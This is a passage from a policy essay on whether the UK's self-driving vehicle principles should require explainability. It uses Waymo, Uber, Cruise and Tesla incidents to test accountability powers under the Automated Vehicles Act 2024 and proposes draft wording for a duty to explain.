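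Video from the buses showed that Waymo's cars were breaking the law, but not why. Waymo gave the reason in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, so a waiting car could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

That feature had existed for some time without causing trouble. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The new predictions sometimes indicated that a waiting car was obstructing a bus. The fault appeared when these predictions activated another instruction, which overrode the instruction to stop for school buses. A reviewer who examined only the instruction to stop would have found nothing wrong with it.

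Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in these incidents. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated every affected car so that it would no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus. In December, Waymo formally recalled the earlier software, which had been in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations but no collisions.

Waymo cars continued to pass school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. From the kerb, this would have looked the same as the autumn incidents, but a software update that changed which instruction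 took priority could not have prevented it, because this time a person had made the mistake.

Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed that bus, and the Waymo car had been the first to stop. A comparison with human drivers would have made it look fairly good, but would not have revealed the fault in the remote assistance. Before deciding on the December recall, Waymo's safety board made such a comparison, reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

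Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports another incident on 25 March. On 9 November, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the earlier fix worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA wants to know what caused them.

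Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were on holiday for part of that time and not every violation leads to a citation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report from the NTSB's separate investigation to take 12 to 24 months.

### The child in Santa Monica

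Waymo's comparison with a human driver is more important in the Santa Monica crash, because the company used it as evidence that its car had performed well. *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (Waymo, 2026) compares the speed at which the car hit the girl, under 6 mph, with the 14 mph that the company's peer-reviewed model gave for an attentive human driver.

Waymo doesn't name the model, but it was probably NIEON, which the company developed to represent an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. In *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), this imaginary driver brakes with steadily increasing force up to a maximum. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the driver's response time depends on how quickly the situation develops. Waymo can make the driver respond faster or slower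 by changing one number, which is similar to choosing a different percentile of the human population.

To reproduce the 14 mph figure, an outsider would need to know what response time Waymo chose, when it judged the danger became apparent, and how hard it assumed the driver would brake. Waymo published none of these. Peer review of the model can show that the method is sound, but not that Waymo applied it correctly to this crash.

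Simple arithmetic shows roughly how much those choices matter. Suppose both the car and the human could brake at 8 m/s² as soon as they reacted. The car must have started braking about 3.2 m before it hit the girl to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, and the human about 1.2 m before. A car travelling at 17 mph covers the 2 m between those points in about a quarter of a second.

Waymo is therefore claiming, in effect, that an attentive human would have braked a quarter of a second later than its car, which is plausible. But if the human reacted a tenth of a second sooner, the impact speed would fall to about 12 mph, and if they reacted a tenth of a second later, it would rise to 16 mph.

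The starting speed matters even more. On the same assumptions, a driver who had slowed to 12 mph because of the school traffic would have stopped at about the point where the car hit the girl, or just short of it, despite reacting more slowly.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) adds a reason to question the car's approach speed. The collision happened where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph school zone. At 17 mph, the car would cover that distance in 1.6 seconds. Either it was already exceeding 15 mph in the school zone, or it sped up on leaving, beside a queue of cars outside a school. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't establish which, and it includes no impact speed to compare with Waymo's.

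A Waymo self-driving car had just dropped off a passenger in front of a school when it struck a child. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA says it will investigate whether the car exercised "appropriate caution". The regulator plans to examine how the system is meant to behave near schools, including whether it keeps to speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

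The NTSB can check more than the public can because it has the video. The Robot Report pointed out that the comparison with a human driver was hard for others to verify because Waymo had not released a video. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Highway Patrol met Waymo to review the incident. When NHTSA opened its school bus query in November 2026, Reuters mentioned the Santa Monica investigation but reported no outcome.

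### Tesla and the missing crash data

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned driver assistance, not a self-driving car, so the driver remained responsible for watching the road. In April 2019, a man was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend.

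The car had uploaded a file of crash data to Tesla within minutes, but Tesla told the plaintiffs' lawyers that it could not find the data they wanted. An expert for the plaintiffs eventually recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla's lawyers said the company had handled the data clumsily but had not deliberately hidden it.

The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that Autopilot had detected the obstruction and failed to warn the driver. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been overriding the car's automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

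The car had recorded the data, so a recorder alone would not have prevented this dispute. The plaintiffs needed a copy that didn't depend on Tesla's ability or willingness to find it. Without an expert who could extract one from the damaged car's computer, they might have gone to trial with a much weaker account of what the system had detected.

### Which cases needed reasons

Investigators could learn more from a record of events alone in some cases than in others. In the table, "reason" means the factor in the software or the company's design that led to the behaviour.

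| Case | What records of events could establish | What required a reason | Would an end-to-end model have made it harder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | When the car detected Herzberg and when it slowed | Why it didn't predict her path, and why it didn't brake | Yes for the prediction, but not for a separate braking rule |
| Cruise, the crash | That the car moved after the impact | Why it pulled over | Yes, if the network chose the manoeuvre |
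| Cruise, the disclosure | That the car had dragged the woman | Nothing about the software | No |
| Waymo, buses in autumn 2025 | That the cars moved off too soon | Why they did | Yes |
| Waymo, bus in January 2026 | The question to the assistant and the reply | Why the assistant answered "No" | No |
| Waymo, Santa Monica | Speed, distances and when the girl came into view | Why the car was doing 17 mph | Yes, if the network set the speed |
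| Tesla | What the system detected and whether it warned the driver | Why it gave no warning, if it had detected the SUV | Possibly, but the dispute over access would have been the same |

Records of what happened were enough to show that Cruise had withheld something important, and they were the main thing the plaintiffs lacked in the Tesla case. Knowing why the cars behaved as they did mattered most for deciding what to repair. Radar had detected Herzberg in good time before the Uber crash, but someone with only a video of it could have recommended better sensors. Waymo's cars could already recognise buses, so retraining them to do so would have been the wrong repair, though someone who knew only that the cars passed buses might have tried it.

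The autumn school bus incidents would probably have been the hardest to solve with an end-to-end model. Waymo's engineers could trace the behaviour to an instruction about priority vehicles and a change in prediction. A single network might have learned to edge past buses from the human drivers in its training data, many of whom do it. The engineers would then have had no instruction to correct. They could have replayed the incidents with the bus's lights or position changed, to see what made the car move off, and then retrained the network. They would also have had to check that this had not changed its behaviour elsewhere.

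An end-to-end model might have avoided the Uber crash. The changing labels were dangerous because a hand-written rule made the software discard Herzberg's tracking history each time it relabelled her. A network that did not have to classify her as a "vehicle" or "bicycle" might have kept track of her as a moving object and braked. But if it had still hit her, the NTSB would have had no list of labels from which to work out why.

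## Does leaving explainability out of the principles weaken accountability?

If a car running software that people can't interpret hit someone in Britain, officials could summon its engineers, search its maker's offices and take every car of that type off the road, but they might still not find out why the car hit that person. The respondents who warned that leaving out explainability could weaken ethical oversight were right only if somebody who has to judge a company needs to know why such a crash happened, and no other British rule would provide that explanation.

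Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Under his definition, an actor is accountable to a forum if the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens doesn't count publishing information as accountability on its own, because nobody in particular has to examine it.

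The actor here is the company, since a car can't answer to anyone. A company can account for its own conduct, such as how it tested its software and why it thought the results were good enough, without knowing why one car stayed in its lane. So an unexplained driving decision weakens accountability only where the forum's judgement depends on the reason for that decision. How often this happens varies a lot between the stages of the British system.

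### Authorisation

The Vehicle Certification Agency will handle applications for authorisation, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence that opened in December 2025. A vehicle must pass the self-driving test and meet any authorisation requirements that ministers set in regulations under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. These requirements can cover the information a company collects and shares. An applicant that gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety commits an offence.

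Leaving explainability out of the principles matters most when a company first applies, because the agency can ask a newcomer any question but can't force it to answer. The Act's information notices, which compel answers, can go only to a company that is already responsible for an authorised vehicle or licensed to operate one. The agency's main leverage over a first-time applicant is the power to refuse, which it could use if the test results left it in doubt about safety. But if the results were good, and neither the principles nor the regulations mentioned explanations, the applicant could reasonably say that it didn't have to provide any.

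### Regulation in use

The powers are much stronger once the car is on the road. The Secretary of State must have arrangements for enquiring into the causes of incidents that might justify enforcement. The Secretary of State can also demand information to investigate "whether, how or why" a vehicle committed a traffic infraction, so Parliament evidently expected someone to ask for reasons. Nobody has tested these powers, because the official text marks this part of the Act as not yet in force.

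The regulator can make a company produce documents, put information into a different form and send staff to answer questions, including engineers abroad with no other connection to the UK. With a warrant, it can search the company's premises, operate the computers there and require people on site to help it understand what it finds.

However, the regulator can often judge what a vehicle did without knowing why it did it. A vehicle commits an infraction if it does something that would be an offence, or attract a penalty charge, with a person in control. The regulator has to assume that nobody can prove anything about that imaginary person's state of mind. In the crash with the child and the van, it could decide that 12 m/s was too fast for that street without learning why the car was going at that speed. It could then fine the company or suspend the authorisation. It could also issue a compliance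 notice that specifies only the result it wants, such as lower speeds beside parked vans, and let the company work out how to achieve it.

The reason matters more when the regulator chooses between these sanctions. The Department for Transport lists the cause of an incident among the factors the regulator should consider. A faulty camera on one car and a planner that gives too little weight to pedestrians could each cause the same crash, but only the planner would justify taking the whole fleet off the road.

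The department expects the Vehicle Certification Agency and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency to share the job of regulating vehicles in use. An agency that authorised a car may therefore have to help decide whether the car's design was at fault. A record, written before authorisation, of how the car was meant to behave would make it harder for the company or the agency to change its account later.

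The child's parents might never hear the answer. Under section 42 of the Act, anyone who obtains information through these powers commits an offence by passing it on, unless regulations or another law allow it. A redress notice can require a company to make up for harm "directly or indirectly". A regulator might try to use one to get the family an explanation, but that would stretch the wording.

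### No-blame investigation

Under Part 3 of the Act, the no-blame inspectors can require information from any person, so they could get it directly from the supplier of a neural network. They can also investigate near misses, because an incident qualifies if it could have caused damage. Their reports may contain findings from which a reader could infer blame, as long as the inspectors express no opinion on who is to blame.

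Bovens counts learning among the purposes of accountability, and this is the stage designed for it. But the inspectors can't impose consequences, and their recommendations are not binding. The Department for Transport also plans a "data-sharing firewall" to stop the regulator from obtaining their evidence. The usual argument for such a barrier is that people speak more freely to investigators who can't punish them. But the barrier also prevents the officials most likely to discover why a car hit someone from passing their evidence to the officials who can suspend the car. The regulator might learn where to look from a published report, but it would have to collect the evidence again.

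### Annual monitoring

Without a principle on explainability, the Secretary of State could leave the subject out of the yearly report on authorised vehicles and still meet the duty in section 38.

In this case the minister gives the account, and the report need not name any company. Leaving explainability out of the principles would make little difference to the investigation of any one crash. But a yearly report would be the obvious place to publish how many serious collisions companies had managed to explain, for instance 14 of that year's 20. If the figure fell as more fleets adopted end-to-end models, Parliament would have an early warning.

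### Civil claims

Compensation law provides one of the better arguments for leaving explainability out. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, as the Department for Transport describes it, the insurer must compensate victims if an insured car caused the incident while driving itself. The family needs to show that the car caused the injury, but not that anyone was at fault or why the car acted as it did. The insurer may argue that the child's own carelessness contributed, although courts expect less care from a child than from an adult.

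The insurer didn't design the car, so its payment doesn't hold the designer to account. The 2018 Act lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as a negligent driver or the vehicle's producer under product liability law. To recover from the producer, the insurer may need to prove that the software was defective, and a record that the system was switched on doesn't prove that. An insurer that can't prove a defect will probably raise its premiums. A robotaxi operator would pay the higher premiums itself, but with a privately owned car, the owner would pay for the manufacturer's mistake.

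Companies may also delete the evidence before an injured person sues. The department is considering making companies keep the data needed for insurance claims for 39 months, which covers the three years people normally have to sue, plus three months to retrieve the data. In England and Wales, however, an injured child's three years don't begin until the child turns 18. If the child in the imagined crash was eight, the company could delete the data almost ten years before the deadline to sue.

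### Prosecution

The person who must be ready to take over the driving, legally called the user-in-charge, is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. According to the government's *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), the company faces civil sanctions instead. The most relevant new offences concern information rather than bad driving, although older ones, such as corporate manslaughter, could still apply after a death.

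| Offence | Section | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an information notice or answering it falsely | 20 | 2 years |
| Giving false safety information, or withholding it when the law requires it | 24 | 5 years |
| The same, if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone | 25 | 14 years |
| Obstructing or misleading an inspector | 66 | 2 years |

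The manager a company nominates as responsible for its safety information can go to prison, and so can a senior manager who consented to the offence.

These are serious penalties for hiding a known danger, but they may do little about a danger that nobody looked for. Suppose one company discovers that its cars are slow to recognise children who step out from behind vans, and leaves this out of a required safety report. If a child is then badly hurt, its managers could face up to 14 years in prison. A second company's cars have the same fault, but the company has never investigated it, so it withholds nothing when it reports that it knows of no such problem. A court might still find that report misleading, in which case the company would have to prove that it took all reasonable precautions. Requiring companies to find out why their cars hit people would reduce their incentive not to look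 for faults.

### Data and the ability to explain

The Department for Transport's December 2025 paper was a call for evidence, so it couldn't impose such a duty, and it didn't propose one. None of its 125 questions was about whether companies should be able to explain their vehicles' decisions, though six were about cyber security, which the government had also kept out of the principles. Respondents could have raised explainability in answering the questions about what evidence an application should contain or which requirements vehicles should meet.

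The paper covers data in more detail. Besides sensor and motion data, the recorder is likely to store the acceleration, braking and steering that the system requested around the time of a collision. Those requests show what the system was trying to do, but not why.

The draft principles of June 2026 still didn't include a duty to explain. The Department for Transport said then that it would consult on the details of authorisation "in due course", so one may still be added there.

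Powers to demand data can't fully replace an explainability principle, as the crash with the child and the van shows. Suppose the regulator sends the company an information notice asking why the car didn't swerve. If the car's log contains the paths it considered and their scores, the company must hand them over.

If the answer requires a replay without the cyclist, the company's duty is less clear. Section 17 lets the regulator demand information in a form "different from that in which it currently exists". That would cover turning a log into plain English, but perhaps not running a new experiment, so the regulator might have to obtain the software and run the replay itself. The inspectors may eventually find this easier, because section 63 allows regulations that would let them require "other forms of assistance".

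The authorities can't use a notice or warrant to get camera data the car never stored, or that version of the software if the company has overwritten it. The Act punishes people who destroy or suppress information to keep it from the authorities, but it doesn't punish a company for building a car that never recorded the information, unless a separate rule required the recording.

### The case for leaving it out

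The government wants to assess self-driving cars much as examiners assess learners, by how they drive. The Department for Transport reports that the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and the Vehicle Certification Agency have adapted the examiners' framework for automated vehicles, at first for commercial pilot schemes. The law also limits the principles to assessing whether a vehicle can travel autonomously and safely, which a car might do even if no one can explain how.

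A principle about the evidence for a vehicle's safety would fit within that limit, as part of draft Principle 10 already does. Britain tests learner drivers on whether they notice hazards as well as on how they drive. Before the practical test, they have to pass a hazard perception test, in which they watch video clips and click when they see a hazard developing. An explanation would give examiners similar information about a self-driving car.

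In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that people often hold machines to a higher standard than each other. Human reasoning is opaque too, even to the person doing it. A driver who says "I braked because I saw the child" may be inventing a reason afterwards, and nobody examines the driver's brain to check. Zerilli and colleagues think it should usually be enough for machines to explain themselves as people do, in terms of beliefs and goals.

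That is a good argument against requiring an account of every value inside a network, but a weaker one against requiring any explanation at all. A bad driver's habits affect one car, while a software fault can affect every car in a fleet, so finding the fault's cause prevents more harm. Investigators can also rerun a car's software without the cyclist, which nobody can do with a driver's brain, so it is fair to require a fuller explanation for the software than for a driver.

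In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that careful testing can justify using something nobody fully understands, and that insisting on explanations at the expense of accuracy could harm patients. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Requiring explainability in self-driving vehicles could cause similar harm. If an opaque system would injure 40 people a year and an explainable one 50, a rule that excluded the opaque system would result in ten more injuries a year.

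London's argument works best where tests are plentiful. There may soon be enough data to test overall injury rates, but not to test how cars handle a dilemma that a fleet encounters ten times a year. The comparison with medicine is also limited because patients can usually refuse a drug, whereas the child never agreed to share the street with the car.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones. She adds that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the model. Her strongest examples make predictions from tidy records, such as criminal histories. Driving from camera images is much harder, and nobody has shown that a fully interpretable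 system can do it as well as the best opaque ones. Her work is a good reason to ask a company why it chose an opaque design, but not to ban such designs.

The philosopher Scott Robbins argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019) that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could cause, not on whether AI made it. Few people need to know why a car changed lanes on an empty road. The catch is that someone who receives an explanation must already know which reasons are acceptable. If people could list those reasons in advance, Robbins suggests, they could program them directly and wouldn't need an opaque model.

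Requiring an explanation for every decision would be wasteful, so the duty to explain should apply mainly to serious incidents and to tests of dangerous situations. A regulator may be unable to list every good reason for swerving, but this is less of a problem for driving because the regulator may still recognise a bad reason, such as always protecting the passenger at a cyclist's expense.

The most practical objection is that a vague principle would produce uninformative reports. If the statement said only that "self-driving vehicles should be explainable", a company could submit heat maps and a few sentences written by its model. Officials without the time or skill to test these explanations might accept them, and the company could later cite that acceptance in its defence. This could be worse than having no principle, but a more precise principle would avoid much of the problem.

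### The case for putting it in

Adding a recorder, or training a network to produce readable outputs, is easiest before thousands of cars are on the road. Companies can update software later, but it is harder to add storage or a faster computer to an existing fleet.

The government may also find it harder to add the duty later. Under section 8, the Secretary of State can generally change the conditions of an existing authorisation only with the company's agreement, or after a breach, a traffic infraction or a failure to meet the self-driving test. Ministers could impose a new requirement on every company through regulations, but by then the companies would have cars on the road and a strong reason to object.

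Supporters of an explainability principle also worry about who will take the blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that if a machine learns from experience and its makers can't predict what it will do, holding them responsible may be unfair, yet the machine can't be responsible either.

Parliament largely closed the legal version of this gap by making a named company responsible for each authorised vehicle, whether or not the company could have predicted what the vehicle did. The regulator can fine that company even if its engineers can't explain what went wrong. But a company that pays a fine without being able to explain the failure has explained and justified very little in Bovens's sense. It may also come to treat fines as a routine business expense if it doesn't know how to prevent the next one.

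In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a nearby human who had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The safety operator in the Uber crash is an obvious candidate, although she had been looking away from the road.

The British Act protects people in the driving seat from much of this, but not all. Their immunity normally ends once the car has properly issued a request to take over and the time allowed has run out. Under section 51, a defendant who relies on the immunity also bears a burden of proof. So if a car issues a request shortly before a crash, the person in the driving seat may need its records to stay out of prison, and an explanation of why the request came so late to show who was at fault.

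The manager a company nominates to answer for its safety information could also take the blame for failures outside their control. The manager must consent to the role, but may have had no say in how the network works. If the company gives the regulator a false explanation, the manager commits the offence too, unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions. Records that others can check would help an honest manager prove this.

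### Three ways to write the duty

A principle, an authorisation condition and a recorder standard would each serve a different purpose. Each example wording below includes a test that a company could fail.

The principle could read:

> The evidence for a vehicle's safety should explain which factors determine how it responds to hazards. From this explanation alone, assessors should be able to predict how the response will change when one feature of a scene changes.

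The assessors need to make the predictions themselves, because the company could get every answer right by running its own software, however poor its account was. They would also need a fair set of scenes. If the car brakes in its lane in 90% of the scenes, anyone could score 90% by always predicting that. The agency could instead choose 100 pairs of scenes, knowing that in half of the pairs the car responds differently to the two scenes. Guessing whether the responses differ would then score about 50%, so a score of 80% would be clearly better than chance.

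One pair of scenes might show the street with the van and the child, with the cyclist in only one version. Suppose the company says in its account that the car will move into the next lane to avoid a pedestrian if that lane is clear. The assessors predict that the car will swerve when they remove the cyclist, but it brakes in its lane. The company must then correct its account or change the car, before any child has been hurt. The test works on an end-to-end model, so it wouldn't exclude a safe but unreadable system whose makers had studied its behaviour carefully. But it could easily miss the slow recognition that caused the imagined crash, unless one of the scenes happened to trigger it.

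A condition of authorisation would deal with the crash itself:

> Within 30 days of a collision that injures someone, the company must replay the event on the same software and report which factors, alone or in pairs, changed the outcome when altered or removed. It must also report how many times it ran each replay, which factors made no difference and what it could not establish. It must give the findings to the injured person or their family in plain language. Until the deadline for legal claims passes, it must keep what others need to repeat the replays.

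The words "alone or in pairs" are there in case the cyclist and a rule against crossing the centre line were each enough to keep the car in its lane. A company that tested them only separately could report that neither mattered. Ten factors require 55 replays, ten for single changes and 45 for pairs. Running each replay 100 times would take 5,500 runs, which is a reasonable amount of computing for investigating a serious injury.

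The family might then receive a letter like this: "The car recognised your child 0.4 seconds later than it should have. If it had recognised your child promptly, or had been travelling at 20 mph, it would have stopped in time. It would not have swerved even if the other lane had been empty." The letter would contain most of what the parents wanted to know, and they could ask an expert to check it. Because the condition would require the report, a company that lied in it could face prosecution under section 24. Ministers would also have to deal with the confidentiality rule in section 42, which appears to cover anyone who receives information under such a requirement. Otherwise the parents might commit an offence by showing the letter to a journalist.

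The condition would be useless if the car hadn't stored enough to replay, so a recorder standard would have to support it:

> From seven seconds before a collision to seven seconds after it, the recorder must store all the sensor data the driving software used, the software version and any random numbers. An independent laboratory must be able to reproduce, to within 10 cm, each path the car chose. If the software compares possible paths, the recorder must also store each path, its score and any veto.

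The laboratory would have to analyse this record to explain what the car did. It could check whether a modular car's planner ever evaluated a swerve, or rerun an end-to-end network with the cyclist removed from the input. Seven cameras that each take ten two-megapixel colour images a second would produce about 6 GB of uncompressed data in 14 seconds, which would fit on an ordinary memory card. Cost is therefore less of an obstacle than privacy, trade secrets and the government's preference for international rules.

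| | Principle | Authorisation condition | Recorder standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it would help | Before authorisation and in the yearly report | After an injury | After a collision |
| Legal force | The minister must have "particular regard" to it | Binding, with fines or suspension for a breach | Binding, if type approval or authorisation requires it |
| What the parents would get | Nothing directly | The findings, in plain language | Nothing, unless somebody analyses the record |
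| Main weakness | May miss the fault that causes a real crash | Comes after the harm and depends on stored data | Supplies evidence but not reasons |

The condition would strengthen accountability most, because only it would make a company explain a particular decision to people who could question the answer. It need not be limited to one company. The *Commentary on provisions of Act* notes that general requirements in regulations are enforceable in the same way as conditions on a single authorisation. Ministers could make the prediction test a general requirement, which would bind companies more tightly than a principle.

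So leaving explainability out of the principles would do little damage if the government put a duty like this somewhere else. If it doesn't, officials will be able to punish companies for crashes that nobody has to explain. The timetable is a concern because, under the Act, the government can't authorise any vehicle until the statement of principles takes effect, but it can do so before making any rule about explanations. Ministers must require each company to supply postal and electronic addresses for official notices, but they can choose whether to require it to explain why its car hit someone.
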